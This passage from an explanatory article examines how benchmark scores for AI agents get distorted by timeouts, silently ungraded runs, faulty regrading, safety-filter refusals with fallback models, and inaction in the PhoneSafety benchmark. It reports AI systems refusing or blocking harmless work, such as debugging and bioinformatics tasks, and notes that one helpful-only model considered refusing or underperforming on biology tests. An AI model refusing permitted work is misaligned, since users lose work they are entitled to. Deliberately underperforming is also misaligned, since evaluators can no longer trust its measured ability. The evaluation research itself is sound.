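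A cheaper approach is to time a known correct solution and add a margin. For tasks with resource problems, Terminal-Bench 2.1 aimed to allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This ensures that the task is possible, but an agent also has to find the solution, and may spend most of its time on failed attempts. A high share of runs on version 2.1 still timed out, so the margin doesn't remove time pressure.

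### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Version 4.0, released in August 2026, replaced these budgets with calibrated ones. The Terminal-Bench team followed a method from an Anthropic engineering post, first running the tasks with generous limits and then choosing settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, and the team reports that frontier models rarely or never reach it.

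The team also removed 8 of the 74 tasks. Two were saturated: every model in the latest generation of each family solved them in all five attempts. Two more had drawn refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. Removing the saturated tasks lowers scores even though no agent has become worse. The benchmark also can no longer show that a model declines work like the two refused tasks.

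The remaining errors are mostly refusals and replies that exceed the output-token limit, so more time would not remove them. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble staying within that limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the evaluation, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it sometimes timed out even with eight hours. The team says that a setting allowing replies of up to 128,000 tokens, which it had not turned on, might have helped.

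Sonnet 5 scored 12.4%, and nobody has measured how much of the shortfall came from this setting. Heavy token use alone doesn't explain it, since Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion tokens in Snorkel AI's table and came second with 61.8%. Rerunning Sonnet 5 with the longer replies would show whether its low score is a real failure.

### Runs that never reached the grader

Missing grades can be harder to notice than timeouts because they may leave no error in the results. A team led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents, to make evaluations more reliable. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note that scaffolds can fail silently, making agents look weaker, and say they modified scaffolds to prevent this. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found such a failure in HAL's own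 results for τ-Bench Airline.

HAL had run each of nine models in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is specific to this benchmark, and Generalist, which handles many kinds of task. Liu compared the scaffolds on the 41 tasks, out of 50, whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. Being general-purpose seemed to make an agent much less accurate.

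The real cause was the way Generalist ended its conversations. τ-Bench grades a run only once the conversation has formally ended, either because the agent called a tool that ends it, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or because the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. Generalist runs its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. If it had transferred the customer earlier, the grader had already run. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually didn't answer the closing message with a stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a zero. These runs contained a median of nine actions, far below any step limit.

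Liu identified the graded runs from a side effect of grading. To check whether the agent left the database in the right state, the grader resets the data and replays the reference solution in the same environment. This adds the reference actions to the list of actions that HAL stores as the agent's own. Liu compared each list with the tool calls in the raw logs and counted a run as graded if the list contained an extra copy of the reference solution or the run had a positive score. HAL had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

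The same side effect can mislead anyone who reads the stored actions instead of the raw logs. 58 records show the complete reference solution even though the agent made no tool calls. Liu's first analysis looked for the reference actions only at the end of each record, so it missed 73 graded Generalist runs in which they were in the middle. Liu later published a correction.

Liu graded the remaining runs by replaying the agents' actions in the benchmark's environment and applying its scoring rule, without running any model. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents, which had been 13 points apart, were tied.

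| Model | Tool-Calling, all runs graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
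| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The tie is an average: Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, but leads by a lot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The missing grades had also distorted comparisons between models in the same scaffold. Under Generalist, GPT-4.1 drops from a tie for fourth place to eighth, because it gained only 7 points while o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 gained 20. Each Generalist score is based on only 40 to 82 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

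Leaving out the ungraded runs would have overcorrected and made Generalist look much better than it was. If HAL graded 51% of Generalist's runs and 30% of all its runs passed, about 59% of the graded runs passed. The rise to 0.43 implies that only about 27% of the ungraded runs deserved a pass.

Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. A run passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but these passes are weak evidence of skill. On tasks that require a change to the database, where doing nothing fails, Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 of the originally ungraded runs that passed these tasks contained the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

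The replay may have understated Generalist's accuracy. For runs that HAL had graded, the replay matched the original score 97% of the time for Tool-Calling but 84% for Generalist, and in nearly all of the Generalist mismatches the original grade was a pass and the replay grade was a fail. Grading every run also doesn't fix the benchmark's flawed tasks. HAL's page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports 24 of them.

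Liu reported the missing grades to HAL on 3 September 2026, along with the reference actions in the records and an error in the cost column. The column included some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked and did not affect 46. A spending limit based on the same count would have given some agents half the budget of others.

The maintainers replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three problems and added notices to the leaderboard. One notice describes Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. As of 3 November, the published scores and archived records were unchanged. People who had downloaded the data earlier, or copied a score into a paper, would not see the notices.

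### When regrading goes wrong

Regrading saved runs takes few resources, but the new grades are only as reliable as the grading software. Liu also examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench in which the simulated customer has tools too, and found three regrades that changed scores for different reasons.

| Part of the benchmark | What changed | What users learned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | The grading code | Release notes warned that old and new scores were not comparable | No pass became a fail, but one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
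| Airline | The criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Release notes listed the changes without such a warning | 77 of 800 results flipped, and model scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The software rebuilt the environment wrongly | The software printed warnings but no error | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

τ²-bench has an interactive mode, in which the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps, and a solo mode, in which it works alone and uses the customer's tools itself. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* reports that success rates fell by up to 25 points when agents moved from solo to interactive mode. The telecom failure began because the regrading command recognised solo runs by looking for one particular agent name, but four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name.

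The command therefore rebuilt the environment for those files without the customer's tools. Whenever it replayed a call to one of these tools, the environment returned an error saying that the tool did not exist. Because of a recent update, the command only printed a warning about such mismatches and continued. None of the changes made with those tools took effect, so the grader compared the wrong final state with the answer key. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the solo agent with the recognised name kept its original score, which confirmed that the name check was at fault.

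The command could have detected this by comparing each replayed tool result with the original and stopping if too many differed. A contributor has proposed adding this check as an option. Evaluators can also first regrade a few runs whose correct scores they know.

Some runs can't be regraded properly because nobody saved what the agent produced. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's finished files into a separate container for grading. If the grader crashes or turns out to be too strict, the team can grade the files again without rerunning the agent. This doesn't help with a run that hit a limit too early, because the agent never did the remaining work.

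### When a fix changes the ranking

Liu's audit suggests that repairs can reorder a leaderboard, but the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had a smaller effect on rankings. They changed 28 of the 89 tasks and raised scores by up to 12 points. *Benchmarks as Software* compared the rankings of 19 agents on the old and new versions and found a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. No agent moved by more than three places.

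A correlation this high still leaves room for many changes. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the number of places each one moved. Imagine dividing the top 18 of 19 agents into six groups of three and swapping the first and third agent in each group. Twelve agents each move two places, so Σ*d*² is 48 and ρ is 0.958. In this example, 18 of the 171 possible pairs of agents, or 11%, change order. By comparison, grading every run reversed 48 of 351 pairs of HAL runs, or 14%, and the banking regrade reversed 4 of 136 pairs of submissions, or 3%. The Terminal-Bench result is good evidence that strong agents stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but it doesn't show that close comparisons survived.

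Whether a fix changes a ranking depends on how unevenly the fault affects the agents. For each agent,

change in score = share of runs affected × change in the success rate of those runs

Grades were missing for 49% of Generalist's runs and 2% of Tool-Calling's. When Liu graded the missing Generalist runs, about 27% passed, which adds 13 points to Generalist's score. Tool-Calling could have gained at most about 2 points. A fault that depends on how an agent ends a conversation, or on how fast it works, can therefore reverse the ranking of two scaffolds even when their scores are far apart.

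Faults in a task affect every agent that attempts it, so the first term is the same for all of them, but the second can still differ. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, 19 were hard, and a fairer grader doesn't help an agent that can't solve the task. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Some repairs also removed undeserved passes. In one task, a broken setup had left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong work. Fixing the setup lowered the task's average pass rate from 53.3% to 36.7%.

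When agents have similar scores, a gain that is slightly larger for one than another can change their order. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but Fable 5 leads by 44.5% to 37.3% on version 4.0. Dropping eight tasks would have raised Fable 5's score only to 37.9% even if it had failed them every time, so something else must have contributed. Possible causes include the longer time limits, the repaired tasks, different run settings and rerun noise, but their effects can't be separated using the published scores.

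No one knows how often faults like HAL's occur on other leaderboards. Liu expects them to be common, because many benchmarks tie grading to the end of a conversation and every new scaffold can end conversations differently. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two leaderboards.

Before fixing anything, an evaluator can count the affected runs for each agent to see whether a fault affected some agents more than others. If a fault stops every agent on the same task, dropping that task keeps the comparison fair. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, tested several models on 32 software bugs and removed one bug for all of them because its container would not build, but counted timeouts as failures. Removing the timeouts would have favoured the slowest models, because they would have had the most failures removed.

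## Scoring refusals and blocked requests in capability tests

Dropping a task for every agent works well when the task is broken, but less well for refusals, because models refuse different tasks and the most capable model may refuse the most. Evaluators also have to find the refusals first, and a refusal, like the missing grades on HAL, can be scored as zero without an error appearing in the log.

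### How refusals, blocks and fallbacks appear in the logs

Anthropic's provider blocks come from classifiers, filters that check each request for topics such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns HTTP status 200, the code for a web request that succeeded. If the filter acts before the model has written anything, the important parts of the reply look like this:

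```
{"stop_reason": "refusal",
 "stop_details": {"category": "cyber"},
 "content": [],
 "usage": {"output_tokens": 0}}
```

A harness that checks only for errors will treat this as an empty message from the model. In Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, an agent that receives such a reply normally stops, and its run goes to the grader. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the resulting zero looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect has an option that turns refusals into errors, but some scaffolds catch every error and would hide these too.

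A refusal by the model can produce the same stop reason as a provider block. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that the category field shows which filter blocked the request. But the field can be blank, so it doesn't always show whether the model or a filter was responsible. A model may also decline in ordinary prose, as B4 did in AISI's study, in which case an evaluator has to search the text to find the refusal.

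With a fallback, another model answers the declined request, and the harness receives what looks like a normal reply.

| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| A filter blocked the request before any output | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, empty content |
| A filter cut off the reply | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, sometimes part of a reply |
| Another model took over | The other model's name, a marker at the switch, and a usage record that lists both attempts |
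| Another model answered because it had taken over earlier | The other model's name and a usage record that lists only its attempt, with no marker |

The last case arises because Anthropic's service keeps a record for about an hour that a conversation has fallen back, and usually sends later requests straight to the fallback model. An evaluator who counts markers might therefore find only one switch in a run where the fallback model did nearly all the work. Bricken and colleagues recommend the usage record as the reliable check. They also note that when several agents work together, only the agent that received the refusal changes model.

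Settings that seem unrelated to refusals can also affect the score. If the harness streams replies as the model writes them, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. Otherwise, it starts the reply again without seeing that text. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, Anthropic's service returns the refusal instead. An evaluator who runs hundreds of tasks at once may therefore record more refusals than one who runs a few at a time.

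### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of approved partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests went automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who sent requests from their own software got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

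Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports many refusals on questions about biology and cybersecurity. The company, which publishes benchmark results, ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback when Fable 5 refused. It also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares the two sets. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th). Its score on the Vals Index, which combines tests of economically useful work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

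The two results differ because counting refusals as failures removes only the successes that the fallback model contributed. These added 37.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and about 0.2 points on the index. If GPQA had made up even 1% of the index, its fall alone would have lowered the index by almost 0.4 points, so such questions must have had almost no weight in it. The stable index shows that the filters hardly affected the work it covers, but it gives no information about the subjects they block.

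The 55.56% score is a very poor estimate of Fable 5's science knowledge. With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, 6.8% of the answers were wrong. If Fable 5 gave all of those wrong answers, it answered 62.4% of the questions and got 89% of them right. If Opus 4.8 gave them all, Fable 5 answered 55.6% of the questions and got every one right. Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the extra filters, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test.

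Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 before its release and published blended scores, which include the fallback's answers. Fable 5 came first on the company's index with 64.9, and the fallback, Opus 4.8, took over in about 8% of tasks. That share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

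Blending moves a model's score toward its fallback's. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of its fallback, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked 9% of questions in both sets of results, so apart from chance, those questions could not contribute to the lead. Fable 5 must therefore have been nearly 8 points ahead on the other 91%.

An agent can be switched to a different model in the middle of a task. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 tasks based on projects that professionals had already completed. The agent works on a virtual machine with the relevant software, and code scores the files it produces. When the evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, the filters sometimes treated science tasks as dangerous and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch wasn't visible in the answer, but Claude Code recorded it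 as a separate log event. The evaluators used these events to separate tasks run entirely on Fable 5 from those that were switched.

| Agent | Untouched tasks | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | not given | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | not given | not given |

The 17.6% could mean that the diverted tasks were harder, or that Opus 4.8 did worse on them than Fable 5 would have. GPT-5.5's 23.8% seems to cover the same untouched tasks. If it does, GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, which favours the second explanation. The 17.6% still doesn't measure either Claude model on its own, since both worked on some of those tasks.

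The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit the three pass rates. If *w* is the share of tasks diverted, then 22.8(1 − *w*) + 17.6*w* = 22.0, so *w* is about 15%. At 35%, the combined rate would have been 21.0%. The 35% and 15% may describe different sets of tasks, so using the 35% to calculate other scores is unsafe.

ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild a program from only its compiled form and documentation, which the cybersecurity filter blocks. Anthropic reported a score only for Mythos 5, because a blended result for Fable 5 would have been little more than a second score for Opus 4.8. The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified results because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private test questions.

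Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how the filters affect scores when the weights are the same. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 with its fallback scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the run in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If those trials account for the whole 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, their success rate was about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's would have been. Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points over the whole benchmark, so the filters may have diverted the kind of task on which Mythos 5 had its largest advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have had difficulty taking over another model's unfinished work. Each score comes from 445 trials, so some of the gap may also be chance.

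### Working out what the fallback contributed

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers tests that used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 79.03% when Vals AI counted every task with help from a fallback as a failure. There were 23 such tasks out of 267, which presumably represent three runs of each of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

Out of 267 runs, a score of 85.02% is 227 successes and a score of 79.03% is 211. The difference of 16 means that the runs with fallback help succeeded 16 times out of 23, or 70%. The other 244 runs succeeded 211 times, or 86.5%. The same calculation gives a much less stable result for SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running).

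| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with fallback help | 23 of 267 | 195 of 262 |
| Successes in those runs | 16 (70%) | 32 (16%) |
| Successes in the other runs | 211 of 244 | 28 of 67 |
| Score, blended | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score, fallback runs as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score, fallback runs left out | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Bounds for Fable 5.1 without blocks | 79.0–87.6% | 10.7–85.1% |

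The choice of scoring rule changes the Terminal-Bench score by at most 7.5 points, but on SRE Bench the highest score is almost four times the lowest. That range is so wide that SRE Bench barely measures Fable 5.1's ability. More than half of the successes in the blended 22.9% score involved another model, so it is a weaker compromise than it appears.

Vals AI's strict rule also has a drawback. It counts a run as failed even if Fable 5.1 did most of the work and the fallback model wrote only one reply near the end. It is unclear how often this happened, because the published counts don't show when the blocks occurred.

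Refusals also affected scores in subjects outside science and security. The strict rule lowered Fable 5.1's score on Legal Research Bench from 55.29% to 54.33%, and on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark from 6.67% to 5.83%. The drop on Harvey's benchmark is an eighth of the model's successes there.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback and reported that the fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. That figure can't replace a count of the runs that used a fallback, because a fallback model may write one short message that decides a task, or thousands of tokens on a task it fails.

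### Which tasks the filters block

LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, collected 10,552 runs by Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks and published the results the day the model came out. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio said it was hard to compare Fable 5.1 numerically with Opus 5 because so few tasks remained and they differed in difficulty, so it described examples of better reasoning instead. With 93 tasks unanswered, the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark are 93 points apart.

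The refusals depended on the subject, as they did with Fable 5 in *DISCERN*. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as studying how viruses escape immunity. It also refused work that was less obviously dangerous, including predicting how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. But it never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write data-processing code.

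The underlying model may well have been able to do much of the blocked work. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for the two models, lists a score of 77.6% on LatchBio's bioinformatics tasks, apparently for Mythos 5.1. Those tasks may differ from the ones LatchBio ran, so the comparison is rough.

Blocks also depended on what the agent did. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, probably because a filter blocked the request itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the agent had begun its analysis. In the median case, the agent had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the refusal. In 40% of these runs, it had opened a particular type of biological data file.

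Blocks late in an attempt can bias a score even within one task. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. In six attempts, it finds and opens the right data file before the filter cuts it off. In the other four, it never finds the file and fails. Excluding the blocked attempts gives a score of 0 out of 4, even though those were the attempts in which the agent made progress. A less capable agent that never found the file would also score zero, but all ten of its attempts would count.

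On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi scaffold and 16.8% in Claude Code. If the model solved 60% of the tasks it answered in each scaffold, counting refusals as failures would give it about 30% in Pi and 50% in Claude Code. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that Claude Code made the model better at biology.

LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. The cause may be text that the scaffold adds to the prompt. Anthropic has a filter against extracting the model's private reasoning, and according to its documentation, a system prompt or tool description can trigger it. A scaffold that requires written reasoning before each action might therefore trigger the filter on harmless tasks. Another possible cause is that agents in different scaffolds open different files. The scaffold's effect also varies by model, so an evaluator can't estimate it with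 one model and apply the estimate to another. With Opus 5, Claude Code had more refusals than Pi on every benchmark except those about biosecurity.

The most capable models can also refuse most often. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model according to its capability. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another newsletter article, reports that Fable 5 diverts biology and chemistry questions but Opus 5 does not, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those areas. Counting blocked requests as failures can therefore rank a model below a weaker one in a subject because it is better at that subject.

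### The same model on a different date

A provider can change a filter without changing the model's name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and brought it back in July with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, compared the two releases in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It found that scores fell sharply on its software benchmark, APEX-SWE, but barely changed on APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting.

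| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, building integrations | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults from system data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Claude Fable 5's average score on the two parts of APEX-SWE fell from 65.5% in June to 54.8% in July. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported the June result, but by July the lead over Opus 4.8 was 9.5 points. Mercor attributes the fall to the new filter, which blocked more harmless debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The model's score on the office tasks in APEX-Agents stayed stable, which supports this explanation because a general decline would probably have lowered that score too.

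Mercor doesn't report how many runs the filter diverted. In June, Fable 5 was about 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE as a whole. If the gap was the same for diagnosing faults, the filter would have had to divert nearly all of those tasks to cause a 19.3-point fall. It could have diverted fewer if Opus 4.8 was especially weak at them, or if switching models partway through lowered scores further. A count of diverted runs would help distinguish these explanations.

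One of Fable 5's original safeguards would have been harder to detect because it altered the model's capabilities while the model was running instead of blocking requests. Anthropic used it to avoid helping competitors develop frontier AI, but had replaced it with a visible fallback by 11 June. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic called the decision to use invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". If someone tested Fable 5's skill at AI research on 10 June, its score may have been too low, and the log would have contained no refusal or fallback to explain why.

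Anthropic also said in June that it was tuning its biology and cybersecurity filters to block fewer harmless requests, so filter changes can raise scores as well as lower them, as they did in July. When an evaluator compares a new model's score with one from three months earlier, the difference may come from changes in the filters. Rerunning a small, fixed set of tasks on the older model would show whether its refusal rate has changed.

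### Which score answers which question

| Treatment of blocked runs | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | What does a customer get without a fallback? | Says little about skill where blocks are common |
| Leave out | How well does the model do on work the filters allow? | The remaining tasks may be unusual |
| Blend with the fallback | What does a customer get with a fallback? | The score belongs to more than one model |
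| Test a version without the safeguards | What can the underlying model do? | Few evaluators have access, and the public can't use that version |

Counting blocked runs as failures suits developers who use the model through their own software and have no fallback. It is wrong for people who use Anthropic's apps, where Anthropic switches models automatically, including for Fable 5.2. The blended score is closer to what they will get. Either score should come from the scaffold and settings the customer will use, because refusal rates varied so much in LatchBio's tests.

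A blended score should be reported with the names of both models. If a filter blocked every request, the blended score would equal the fallback model's, and a leaderboard could list one model twice under different names. The blended score is also a poor guide for choosing a main model for work that gets blocked. On SRE Bench, a customer might do just as well by sending every task to Opus 5, which in many cases costs less per token than Fable 5.1. Vals AI's blended figure doesn't show Opus 5's results separately.

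The conditional score S/(S+F), which leaves out blocked runs, is useful for comparing models on work that the filters allow. The evaluator has to compare every model on the same tasks, as *Agents' Last Exam* appears to have done with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Using the same tasks would not fix a comparison based on only seven of them, and the result would not apply to the subjects the filters removed.

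Only testing a version without the relevant safeguards can show what the weights can do on tasks the safeguards block. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus 4.8 handles much of the work on those tasks. Anthropic judges its cybersecurity filters extremely difficult to break, but not impossible, and a thief who stole the weights would not face them. A risk assessment therefore needs results from Mythos 5.

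Removing a model's safety classifiers doesn't remove every refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 does not include Fable 5's classifiers, but the model is still trained to decline harmful requests. For many of its biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic also found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused the same tasks, so testing it could not have shown this.

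Helpful-only versions can still give results that are too low. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That version was also an earlier snapshot. Anthropic expected its dangerous capabilities to be similar to the final model's but did not compare them directly. Evaluators should check a helpful-only model's transcripts for refusals too, and compare it with the released model on harmless tasks to see whether removing the safeguards changed its general ability.

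Developers control access to these versions. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Most evaluators have only the public model, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the filters wouldn't resolve the problem anyway, because the public can't use the unfiltered model. That is a good objection to using Mythos 5's score to sell Fable 5, but it doesn't apply to a risk assessment, which has to consider what could happen if the safeguards failed.

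## Scoring safety tests when the agent fails to act

A safety test that records only whether harm occurred can't distinguish a careful agent from one that did no harm because it couldn't act.

### Safe, unsafe or neither

Tang and colleagues did this in PhoneSafety, a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones. People carried out tasks in more than 130 Chinese apps on real Android phones, producing 4,512 recordings totaling about 75,000 steps. From these, the researchers picked 700 moments when the next action could determine whether the user came to harm. The agent sees the user's instruction, its recent actions and the current screen, and proposes one action. Because each test starts at the decision, even an agent that navigates badly has to make it.

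Each moment has a reference safe action and a reference unsafe action. If the safe action is to ask the user or end the task, the agent usually only has to choose that type of action. If it is a tap, the agent has to tap close to the right place on the screen. Anything that matches neither reference, including misplaced taps, leaving the page and malformed output, counts as "no useful action".

With *N* moments, the scores are:

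- safe-action rate = safe actions / *N*
- unsafe-action rate = unsafe actions / *N*
- no-useful-action rate = all other outputs / *N*
- conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

The main results cover eight agents and 684 moments, because code could not score the other 16.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
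| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM 9B acted unsafely in only 9.5% of cases, the second-lowest rate of the eight, but it did nothing useful in 71.5%. It ranks fifth by safe actions and fourth by conditional safety, so its rank depends heavily on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely slightly more often than AutoGLM, but took the safe action more than three times as often.

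### Is inaction a sign of low ability?

Tang and colleagues also tested the agents on 7,168 ordinary phone steps unrelated to safety. Agents that did better on these steps also took a useful action, safe or unsafe, more often in PhoneSafety (correlation 0.906). Performance on the ordinary steps correlated much less with conditional safety (0.239).

With eight agents, one outlier can strongly affect a correlation. AutoGLM was last on both measures in the first comparison, and without it the correlation falls from 0.906 to about 0.79, which is still strong.

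In an experiment, the researchers removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments, leaving five models with only the instruction and the history. On average, inaction rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. If only unsafe actions were counted, the models would have seemed about three times safer without the screenshots. But safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%, so the models had not become more careful.

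Inaction can depend on an agent's prompt as well as its ability. In another experiment, the researchers changed the prompt to let agents act without asking again if the user's instruction already gave enough authority. Inaction rose from 38.0% to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini, but fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The models were the same, so the inaction category also reflects how well the prompt fits the reference actions.

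Some of the 2,390 outputs counted as no useful action were reasonable. In 98 of them, the agent asked the user for help where the reference answer was a specific action on the screen. Counting these 98 as safe would raise AutoGLM's safe-action rate from 19.0% to 23.5% without changing the ranking. The rest may include other reasonable outputs.

The causes of inaction also vary with the type of case. When the user asks for something harmful and the safe response is to end the task, any readable attempt to continue counts as unsafe, so only unreadable output can count as no useful action. On a deceptive screen, a misplaced tap can count too. Tang and colleagues accept that the category combines problems with language, familiarity with apps, perception, aim and formatting. A developer who wants to reduce inaction has to read the outputs to find out which is responsible.

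### What conditional safety leaves out

Like other conditional scores, conditional safety compares agents on different cases. AutoGLM did something useful at only 195 moments, and 175 of them came from two of the benchmark's five families. In one, the agent has to refuse a harmful instruction, and AutoGLM was safe in 31 of 95 cases. In the other, it has to get the user's confirmation, and AutoGLM was safe in all 80 cases. Its conditional safety of 66.7% is mostly an average of these two very different results.

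The perfect record may be partly a product of the scoring. An unauthorised payment usually requires an accurate tap, while asking for confirmation doesn't. If an agent tries to pay but misses the button, its unsafe choice is scored as no useful action, while its safe choices still count as safe. AutoGLM did nothing useful in the other 136 confirmation cases, and the published counts don't show how many of these were missed taps. But on a set of 102 moments where the safe and unsafe actions were both taps, AutoGLM never hit either target.

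The choice of cases can change a safety score substantially. MobileAgent 3.5's conditional safety was 31.4% over all the moments but 80.0% on the 102 that required taps. The smaller set excludes cases where the safe response is to end the task, such as harmful instructions, which MobileAgent handled safely only 3.1% of the time.

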